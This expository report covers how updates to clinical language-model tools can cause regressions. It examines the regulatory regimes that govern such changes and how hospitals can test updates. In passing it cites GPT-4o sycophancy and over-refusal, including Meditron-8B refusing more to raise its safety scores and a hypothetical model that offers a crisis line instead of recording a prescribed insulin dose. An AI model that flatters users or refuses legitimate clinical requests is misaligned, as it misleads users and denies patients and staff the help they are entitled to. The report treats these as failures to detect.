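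Version pinning would not have protected a hospital, because all three faults could affect a model whose weights stayed the same. How the hospital accessed the model mattered more. McAllister reports that the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% through Google's, while the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a tester working in a single session might have seen only good answers or only bad ones.

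Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the systems that serve users. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. His objection is reasonable for the third fault, because checking that the software never discards the most likely token should be far more sensitive than looking for a small fall in exam scores. However, only the company running the model can do this check.

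### Reports since then

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced several weeks of complaints to three product changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Faster but slightly less capable answers |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug cleared it on every later turn, making Claude forgetful and repetitive |
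| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

The third change was a prompt instruction that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a regression.

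Anthropic had trouble reproducing the second problem partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have. The problem did not affect developers who used the models directly through the API, so a test run only there would have missed it, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

The measured loss of 3% looks small beside the complaints, but it covers only the instruction about length, which was in effect for four days. Fortune (2026) reports that users cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Many of the complaints came before that instruction, and Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure for the memory bug, which may have done more harm to long tasks.

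Sometimes an investigation finds no main cause. After OpenAI's Codex team looked into complaints that its coding tool had got worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributed them to a combination of small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. Faults can also persist across several models. In April 2026, a user noticed that OpenAI's coding tool kept putting the word "goblin" into unrelated work. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI traced the habit to errors in reinforcement learning that had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. If each new version inherits a fault from its predecessor, comparing the two may not reveal it, which is another reason to keep an older reference version.

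### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Published incidents are a poor sample of faulty updates because they mostly involve widely used products and faults that users can see. Suppose one in 100,000 people affected by a fault complains in public. A fault that reaches 500 million people would produce about 5,000 complaints, while one that reaches a hospital's 10,000 staff would probably produce none. Programmers also find out quickly when code fails to run, while clinicians often get no such signal.

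Companies also choose how much to disclose. In early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "screwed up" part of a new ChatGPT version, as Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*. This offhand admission is much less useful to a hospital than OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update, though even that account gives no failure rate. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but one withdrawal does not establish a failure rate of one in five, because the other updates may have caused losses that nobody noticed.

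Medical devices have a more systematic record. The FDA examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software (*General Principles of Software Validation*, 2002). In 192 of those 242, or 79%, the defect came from a change made after the software's first release. This is strong evidence that changes to working medical software need careful testing.

However, the 79% figure is the share of software recalls that followed a change, and the share of changes that led to a recall could be far lower. The 192 recalls would represent 1% of changes if makers had released 19,200 in those years, or 10% if they had released 1,920. The count also covers conventional software from the 1990s, whose faults were usually easier to reproduce than those of a language model. To estimate a rate for clinical language models, hospitals would have to record every update they receive,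 including the uneventful ones, and test each in the same way.

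## Medical device rules on changing an authorised model

Medical device law can require the maker of a clinical language model to test an update, record it or get permission before releasing it. These duties apply only if the product counts as a medical device, and many language model tools hospitals use every day may not.

### Which clinical language models are devices

In the United States, whether software is a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a device, whatever technology it contains. Foundation models typically are not devices, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), because their developers do not generally intend them for medical use. A company that adapts another developer's foundation model to suggest diagnoses may have made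 a device. If so, it is responsible for the whole product, including the underlying model.

The FDA gives clinical documentation and insurance pre-authorisation as examples of uses that may fall outside its jurisdiction. US law also excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the reasons for a recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on the software. This exclusion does not cover software that advises patients. A tool that turns a consultation into a note is therefore probably not a medical device under US law, while one that tells patients how much insulin to take is. Tools that draft replies to patients' messages are harder to classify, because the same tool may confirm one patient's appointment and comment on a drug's side effects for another.

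The FDA has not settled these borderline cases. In its latest paper on generative AI, the agency acknowledges that some or all of the uses now spreading through health care may fall outside its oversight, but it does not specify which ones, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

European and British officials seem to count more software as medical devices than US officials do. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, sends or searches records, but software that creates or alters medical information for a patient's care may be a device. In 2025, NHS England told hospitals that an AI scribe would probably qualify as a device if it used generative AI to summarise consultations. The same tool may therefore be regulated as a device in Leeds but not in Boston. If an update made it leave anticoagulants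 out of summaries, a Boston hospital could not assume that any regulator had required the update to be tested.

### When a change needs a new US submission

Many moderate-risk devices enter the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must file again if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA (2025) restated this rule in its clearance letter for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Under the law, a device sold without a required filing is adulterated and misbranded. Smaller changes need no submission, but the maker must still review, approve and document them.

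The device maker first decides whether a change is significant, and an improvement can be. The FDA advised in 2017 guidance that a change intended to make a device much safer is likely to need a new submission. The device maker may therefore still have to file one when the developer of the foundation model it uses describes a retraining as a safety improvement.

The FDA also tells makers to compare each change with the version it last cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then. This gives every update a fixed reference version, which protects against bio-creep. The protection depends on the quality of the maker's tests, because the FDA normally doesn't see changes that the maker has judged insignificant.

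### How a change control plan works

A maker that expects to make frequent updates to a device can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The maker can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly. The idea appeared in an FDA discussion paper in 2019, and the agency authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress gave the plans a firm legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

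Under the same section, a competitor seeking clearance by comparison with an existing device must use the version the FDA originally cleared, not one the maker has since altered under its plan. Otherwise, a small accepted loss in performance in one product could lower the standard for the next.

A maker can also add a PCCP to a device already on sale. For example, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Glucommander, a tool for managing blood glucose, records that its maker filed a new submission partly to establish a PCCP.

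FDA (2024) set out what a plan for AI software should contain in final guidance, which it reissued in August 2025. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change the maker wants to make and the performance it expects afterwards. The FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, evaluate the result and release the update.
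- The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes interact.

The protocol is the main safeguard against regressions. The maker must describe test data that represent the patients who will use the device, and keep those data separate from any training data. The maker must also set the measures, statistical analysis and acceptance criteria before testing an update. If an update fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

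A protocol for a language model could follow the same pattern. For example, a diabetes app might use a model to extract glucose readings and symptoms from patients' spoken messages. The protocol might allow the maker to switch to a newer model if it makes no dangerous mistakes on 3,000 independent recorded messages (enough to rule out a rate of such mistakes above about 1 in 1,000) and if it is worse at recognising symptoms by no more than a stated margin.

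The FDA expects the maker to explain how it will retrain the software. This is hard for a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google, because it usually does not know what training the next version will receive. The company can describe its tests in detail but can say little about the change itself.

Device makers have objected to the guidance for a different reason. Their trade association called it "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for PCCPs (McCarty, 2025, *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*).

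### UpDoc's plan

UpDoc's clearance in December 2025 included a PCCP. A clinician chooses the patient's insulin, doses, glucose targets and rules for adjusting doses. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc says there are six categories of permitted change but lists five. The company's own summary also lists five. They are changes to default settings and clinical definitions, new insulin products, additional dosing features, changes to the user interface, and alternative ways of entering data. For example, the company may change the default target range for fasting glucose, add Spanish, or import readings from a new glucose monitor.

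Every change must pass all the automated tests. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly, and all unit conversions must be correct. Experts also review the clinical content, and the company tells patients and clinicians what has changed.

None of the listed changes covers replacing a language model. The closest category is alternative data input, which includes new voice commands, but the company may use it only if data quality stays the same. A new model behind an existing voice feature could make more errors in recognising or interpreting what patients say. The company would have to assess such a change outside the plan and decide whether it needed a new submission.

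A perfect test score is also weaker evidence for a language model than for ordinary code, because a language model's answers vary between runs, while a unit conversion that works once will work every time. A model could record 300 spoken readings correctly and still have an error rate of 1%. At that rate, a patient who reported one reading a day would have a wrong number recorded three or four times a year.

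UpDoc's design limits the harm from a single wrong number. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, no adjustment can exceed 20%, so one misheard reading could change a 40-unit dose by at most 8 units. Missed symptoms could be more serious, because a report of new symptoms triggers the app to stop increasing the dose, or to lock and send the patient to a doctor.

### Whether the FDA has cleared a device that uses a language model

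On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, and neither the clearance letter nor the decision summary mentions a language model. They refer only to a "Conversation Service" that takes in what patients type or speak.

Commentators disagree about which clearance the company meant. The law firm McGuireWoods links the announcement to the December 2025 letter. Innolitics, an FDA review consultancy, was less sure in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), because makers often announce a clearance before it appears in the public database. By August, Innolitics was citing the December clearance as proof that a narrow language model function could get 510(k) clearance.

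The company more likely meant the December clearance, since that device has the same name and a conversational interface. Press reports from 2024 also described UpDoc as using GPT-4 and models from Google. If the company's announcement is accurate, the FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model, whichever clearance the company meant. FDA records do not confirm this. They also cannot confirm that UpDoc was the first, because another maker's public documents might also leave out the model.

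A clinician sets UpDoc's treatment rules and deterministic software calculates the dose, so the FDA's clearance is no precedent for a language model that chooses a treatment. Innolitics considers the main risk to be that the model extracts the wrong facts or passes them to the wrong place. The model's ability to do both correctly is also what needs testing after an update. A hospital cannot tell from the public record which model the company tested, or whether the same one is still running.

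### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. On its website, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not convey what evidence makers will need. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Formal advice, binding or not, could be years away. The agency took from 2019 to December 2024 to turn its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices into final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

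The paper is still the best indication of how the FDA might treat updates to language models. Under its approach, a product's risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The maker would then test the product somewhat as medicine tests doctors, an analogy that FDA officials draw. It would first run a large set of standard tests without patients. Depending on the risk, it would then check the product under more realistic conditions, for example with a shadow run, trained actors or a clinical trial.

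The tests would cover ten elements, described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026):

| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Sending too many or too few patients for urgent care |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation; over-refusal also counts as a failure |
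| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; unit conversions |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear language for people with limited health knowledge |
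| Reliability | Consistency | Repeated runs, reworded questions and long conversations |
| Reliability | Performance in subgroups | Differences by demographic group, dialect or accent |
| Acting on its own | Use of tools | Recognising tool errors; asking a person before an irreversible step |

Counting over-refusal as a safety failure is important for updates because a developer can make a model score better on harmful requests by making it refuse more, as happened with Meditron-8B. Under the FDA's scheme, the same change could make a product fail an element it had passed before. The scheme would also have revealed that GPT-5.3 Instant had become worse at asking for context before a referral.

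After a change, the maker would have the device "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities" tested before it went on sale, so the original results would serve as the baseline. The FDA suggests a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as one way to manage this process. The maker would have to test the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, so a good score for the foundation model alone would not be enough.

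Comparing an update with a fixed reference, such as the original results, would not show whether it had lost improvements made since launch. A newer foundation model may also have been trained on a public test, which would raise its score without making it better at medicine. The FDA recognises this problem, and a sealed set of test cases would reduce it.

The FDA would let another language model grade the answers if that model was independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. For example, an OpenAI model could not grade a product built on another OpenAI model.

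### When the foundation model's developer makes the change

Question 24 concerns how device makers should detect and assess changes made by the developer of a foundation model. The law firm Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the developer may influence the model's refusals, content policies and version control. A device's behaviour could therefore change even if its maker alters nothing.

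The FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as possible safeguards. It has not decided how much oversight such changes need. The options range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Requiring authorisation for every retrained model would protect patients better in theory, but the developer could retire the old version before the FDA finished its review.

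The paper also suggests a voluntary master file for foundation models. A developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model's design, training data and known failures in health care, and about its commitments to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

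Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares the idea to an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug companies that buy them. Drug rules require the holder of such a master file to notify the companies relying on it when the information changes, but a foundation model's developer would choose whether to file at all. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A commitment to give notice would also be of limited use unless it left enough time to test the new version.

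### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, many with competing advice, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS in *GenAI*. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, they argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is fair for faults that a maker can find in its own tests, since a hospital usually cannot inspect the model. Making companies legally responsible would not remove the need for local testing, because the weakness of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan could not have been found without Michigan's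 data.

Business groups were more concerned about the burden of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by a product's independence and the consequences of its errors, but opposes letting that judgement automatically determine a device's approval route. The Chamber also wants standards bodies and industry to help write the tests. It asks for tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, rather than measures of general "competency". Task-by-task results would make regressions easier to find, so industry and hospitals share an interest on this point.

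The sharpest disagreement may be over when makers should gather evidence. The FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this approach, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model at one moment. Innolitics sells the engineering work that such monitoring would require, so it has a commercial interest, but its argument is sound for products that change often. The FDA would still need enough evidence at launch to set a baseline, and monitoring patient outcomes could take many months to reveal a rare harm.

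In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will make the exchange. The agency has suggested something similar for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to do it. She also notes that current quality rules require new verification when a design changes, but a generative AI product's performance may drift without a design change. Her most serious criticism is that the FDA discusses how to test these devices without explaining how a maker should set its acceptance criteria. Requiring a maker to repeat its original tests would do little good if it had set the pass mark too low.

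In an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to update its adverse event reporting system to capture problems such as unstable algorithms, according to the trade magazine 24x7. This would help fill a gap in the evidence on updates, since incident reports now come mostly from the companies responsible.

### Changes under EU law

In the European Union, two laws may apply to the same update. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must also approve any change that could affect safety or performance. Makers of other assessed devices must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes, and the notified body decides how closely to examine them.

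The term "significant change" applies more narrowly, to some older devices that may stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028 under certificates or declarations made under the previous rules. They may stay only if their makers do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. A changed algorithm can be a significant change under EU guidance, so a maker that added a new language model to such a device could lose this temporary permission and have to meet the current rules in full.

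The AI Act also generally treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The provider then needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore reduce the need for later reassessment by describing future model replacements, and the tests for them, in the first assessment. The Act expressly exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning after sale. It is less clear how much detail a provider would need to give about a replacement model that does not yet exist.

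These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed them to December 2, 2027, or, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. Developers of general-purpose models must already give documentation to companies that build on their models and keep it up to date. The documentation helps a device maker understand a new version, but this duty does not require the developer to keep the old one running.

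A hospital can also take on the provider's duties under the AI Act if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The device regulation partly exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, but the hospital must document them and justify why no equivalent product on the market would do. Before a hospital fine-tunes its own model for diagnosis, it should establish whether it would take on the provider's duties and whether the exemption would apply.

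### Changes under UK law

British device law still largely follows the EU's older directives. Many software products fall into class I, the lowest-risk class, whose makers declare that their products meet the rules without an outside assessment. These makers can also replace a language model on their own judgement, though they must update their technical records and watch for problems after release. For higher classes, the maker must tell an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, about substantial changes.

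Great Britain also accepts devices approved under EU rules, so in practice a European assessment often covers the product there. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. The three regulators recommend plans that are limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users. The principles do not themselves exempt a maker from any review the law requires.

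### One retrained model under each regime

Suppose a maker sells a diabetes app similar to UpDoc that uses a rented language model to interpret what patients say. The model's developer retrains it to respond more cautiously to possible overdoses and gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the old version. The new version scores better on the developer's safety tests. But when a patient says "I took 60 units last night", it sometimes offers a crisis line and records no dose, even though 60 units is the patient's prescribed dose.

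| Regime | Who reviews the change besides the maker | Can the maker agree the change in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| US device | The FDA, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, with a PCCP that covers it |
| EU device regulation, class IIa or above | A notified body, depending on the device's class and the change | Partly, by agreeing with the notified body how to handle it |
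| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | A notified body, if the change is a substantial modification | Yes, by planning it in the first assessment |
| UK device above class I | An approved body, if the change is substantial | Partly, by agreeing with the approved body how to handle it |
| UK class I device | Nobody | Not needed |
| Product that is not a device | Nobody | Not needed |

In the United States, the maker would probably need a new 510(k), because missing doses could affect the app's next recommendation. A plan like UpDoc's would not cover the change. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, from September 29 to December 23, 2025. If a new review took as long and the maker filed the day it received notice, it would lose the old model 25 days before the decision. With three months' notice, as OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o, the maker would have about a week to finish its tests and write the submission.

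A PCCP that did cover new models would spare the maker the wait for a decision, but it would not help if the new version failed a test. The protocol would forbid the maker to release that version, and the model's developer would have switched off the old one. The EU's rules on planned changes have the same weakness. All of these regimes work best when the maker can keep selling the version it has already tested, which a maker that rents its model cannot guarantee.

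In Britain, the result depends heavily on the app's class. If the maker of a class I app had missed the unrecorded doses in its own tests, it could release the new model the same day without breaking any rule on prior approval, though it would still be responsible for the device's safety. The maker of a higher-class app would face an outside check, with the same risk that the old model would be gone before the check was complete.

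UpDoc lets patients enter their data by hand, so the company could turn off the conversation and keep the dose calculator running while it tested a new model. A tool that depends on a language model for every function has no such fallback, so its maker would need a second model that had already passed the same tests.

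## How hospitals test updates, with a worked acceptance test

A hospital has to decide whether a new version is safe for its own patients, whatever the law requires of the maker. Most US hospitals say they check at least some of their AI tools, but the national surveys have not measured how many retest a language model after an update.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied predictive AI, the older kind of tool that estimates risks such as readmission. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that 65% of US hospitals used these tools. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the tools' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

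A later federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated the accuracy of at least a few of their models in 2024, and 71% had evaluated most or all of them. In 2023, 63% had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Those shares are almost the same as Nong's, so her team probably also counted only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models.

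Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 18% did not know whether it monitored them after installation. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, so in these hospitals it may be unclear who would notice a faulty update. The published categories also do not distinguish retesting after an update from a single check at purchase.

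Language models have since overtaken predictive AI in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. About a third used it to write discharge summaries, and 42% used it for messages to patients. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from outside developers and 29% had built or adapted their own. The study did not measure whether hospitals tested the tools.

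The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists several reasons Nong's team suggested for why hospitals skip testing. They include cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it. All of these apply more strongly to updates, because a hospital buys a tool once but may have to test it several times a year.

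### What the guidance asks for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and patient organisations. They ask hospitals to validate tools regularly and to agree with vendors on how they will be told about model changes that call for an unplanned check. Under the guidance, a hospital should treat a sharp drop in performance after an update as a patient safety event. It can then share the details through an independent safety organisation without identifying itself or its patients.

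The guidance recommends frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and periodic ones for tools that help with documentation. That distinction works poorly for language models because a summary tool helps with documentation, but a summary that leaves out an anticoagulant can change a clinical decision. A hospital would do better to set the frequency by how much harm a wrong output could cause.

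In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, and CHAI released detailed playbooks to go with the guidance, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification covers an organisation's governance and does not evaluate individual AI products. A certified hospital should therefore have a process for handling updates, but certification is not evidence that the latest version of any tool passed a test.

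Hospitals have published few accounts of replacing the language model behind a working tool. The closest example is the update to Epic's sepsis model, where researchers could not run both versions silently because clinicians already relied on the alerts. A hospital that wants a silent comparison has to arrange it before switching models.

### What a contract can secure

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry coalition that advises the US government, offers hospitals sample contract wording. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) covers AI products in general, and some of its terms need strengthening for a product built on a rented model:

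| Subject | Sample term | Useful addition for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days for ordinary updates, 72 hours for urgent security patches | The exact old and new versions of the foundation model |
| Testing | The vendor installs the update in a test system first | The same prompt, document library and settings as the live product |
| Refusal | The hospital may delay or reject an update that fails its criteria | Version pinning until the hospital accepts the new version |
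| Rollback | The vendor helps restore the previous version if performance falls | A stated period in which both versions remain available |
| Retirement | 12 to 18 months' notice | The retirement date of the foundation model, as soon as the vendor knows it |

A vendor can promise 12 months' notice before it retires its own product, but it cannot keep a foundation model running after the developer switches it off. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If the vendor takes a month to adapt its product and then gives the hospital 30 days' notice, the old version could disappear on the day the notice expires, and a hospital that rejected the update would have to stop using the tool.

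The guide recommends requiring the hospital's approval for updates that change the model's architecture, default security settings, data processing or connections to other systems. Retraining can change the model's answers without changing any of these, so a safer clause would cover any change to the weights, system prompt, safety filter, retrieval library or output settings.

According to the guide, major vendors sometimes also reset a hospital's customised settings to their defaults during an update, and staff may spend considerable time restoring them. If a hospital had instructed a summary tool to always list anticoagulants first, a reset could remove that instruction even if the model itself did not change. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore wants hospitals to recheck their settings after every update and to plan for the period before staff have restored them.

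Large health systems have the best chance of getting these terms. A rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, even if it does not allow version pinning. The hospital can still ask which model the product runs on and when that model will be retired, and save the answers with its test results.

### Building a regression suite

Software engineers rerun a fixed set of tests after each change to a program, a practice called regression testing. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) examined how to apply it to language models accessed over the internet, using toxic text detection as a case study. They argued that the practice needs to change for these models because correctness means something different, small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and the same prompt can produce different answers.

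No version will answer everything correctly, so one new error is not enough to reject an update, and the hospital has to judge most cases in its regression suite in groups. The suite should include several wordings of important questions, and the hospital should run each wording more than once. The hospital also has to decide whether the vendor may adjust the prompt for the new model before the test. Allowing this seems reasonable if the vendor has not seen the test cases, since patients will get the finished product's answers.

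Most test cases should come from the hospital's own work. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a multicentre study, found that performance on complex tasks was more sensitive to each centre's terminology and report structure. Later releases generally scored higher, but models released in the same period varied so much that a recent release date did not reliably predict clinical performance.

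To build the suite, a hospital can draw a random sample of real questions from the past few months, remove patient identifiers, and add extra cases from high-risk areas. Two pharmacists or doctors then answer each question without the tool, and a third settles any disagreement. They work without the tool because an answer key taken from drafts that clinicians had accepted would favour the old version. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a similar effect in a system in use. The system's output influenced staff's classifications, which then became training data and affected how well the updated model appeared to perform.

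A medication tool might need these kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Example | Result that counts against an update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | The usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug | A correct answer becomes wrong |
| Rewording | The same question with a brand name instead of the generic name | The advice changes |
| Small but important change | A kidney function of 28 instead of 82 | The advice stays the same when it should change |
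| Legitimate question that sounds risky | Converting oral morphine to an injected dose | The model refuses or gives no usable dose |
| Request it should refuse | Help hiding missing fentanyl from a stock count | The model complies |
| Error no version may make | A request for amoxicillin despite a severe penicillin allergy | The model makes the error even once |

The suite needs the third kind of case as well as rewordings, because a model that ignored kidney function would still answer the rewordings consistently. It also needs both legitimate and improper requests, and the hospital should report the refusal score for each type separately so that a gain in one doesn't hide a loss in the other.

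The last kind should contain only errors that could cause serious harm and that clinicians agree are errors. If the list includes matters that good doctors disagree on, every version will fail it and staff will start to ignore it. The list also has to be long, because passing a few hundred cases cannot rule out a rare error.

*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* compares this kind of repeated testing to the control materials that laboratories run to check their equipment. The results are useful only if the hospital knows exactly what it tested. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* lists what to record, including the model version, date, full prompts, system instructions, settings, retrieval sources and any human edits. Without that record, a hospital that found a regression could not tell whether the model or the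 hospital's prompt had changed.

### Checking the grader

A hospital that uses a language model to grade answers has to test the grader too. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 30 medical tests on 61 models. They used two language models to grade most of the open-ended tests, but human raters preferred a different grader for one test of diagnostic reasoning. A grader that works well for one task may therefore be a poor choice for another.

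One useful way to check the grader is to plant errors. A pharmacist takes 100 correct answers and changes one fact in each, for example turning micrograms into milligrams or deleting the word "not". If the grader still accepts 15 of them, it misses too many errors to grade doses alone. The hospital should also give it 100 correct answers in unusual wording to see how many it wrongly rejects.

The answer key may be wrong as well. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer models could correct poor reference answers. A pharmacist should therefore check the key before counting any answer as lost or gained.

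Finally, the hospital needs to pin the grader's version and grade both sets of answers with that version. Otherwise an update to the grader could look like a change in the tool.

### A worked example

The hospital, the tool and all the numbers in this example are invented. Nurses and doctors use the tool to ask about medicines, and a pharmacist checks every order before the patient receives the drug. The vendor wants to move the tool to a new foundation model.

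The hospital's suite has 1,200 cases in ten groups, including 150 on adjusting doses for poor kidney function. Before the test, a committee of clinicians and patients set a margin of 2 points for the whole suite and 5 points for kidney dosing. They accepted the wider margin because of the pharmacists' check and would have wanted a smaller margin for a tool that advised patients directly.

In one kidney case, an 86-year-old woman who weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL needs enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, for a blood clot. Most laboratories would estimate her kidney function at about 49, but the older formula behind many drug labels gives about 26. The US label calls for one injection a day instead of two below 30, so a model that used the laboratory's estimate would double her daily dose.

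The old version answers 984 cases correctly and the new one 1,002:

| Group | Cases | Lost | Gained | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole suite | 1,200 | 72 | 90 | +1.5 (−0.6 to +3.6) |
| Kidney dosing | 150 | 12 | 2 | −6.7 (−11.4 to −1.9) |
| Other nine groups | 1,050 | 60 | 88 | +2.7 (+0.4 to +4.9) |

The new version passes easily on the whole suite because the interval stays above −2, but it got worse at kidney dosing. If the two versions were equally good at kidney dosing, the 14 changed marks would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 1.3% of the time.

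This result does not prove a loss, because the hospital examined ten groups and picked out the worst. Even if the update had changed nothing in any group, there would be up to a 12% chance that at least one of the ten would look this uneven. The usual correction requires a probability below 0.5% in each group, and this group's is 1.3%.

Approving the update on those grounds would be a mistake. Missing the corrected threshold does not show that the update is safe, and the interval for kidney dosing includes a loss of 11 percentage points. If staff ask 500 kidney-dosing questions a month, that loss would mean about 55 more wrong answers. Gains elsewhere do not make up for this, because better answers about skin creams do not help the woman on enoxaparin.

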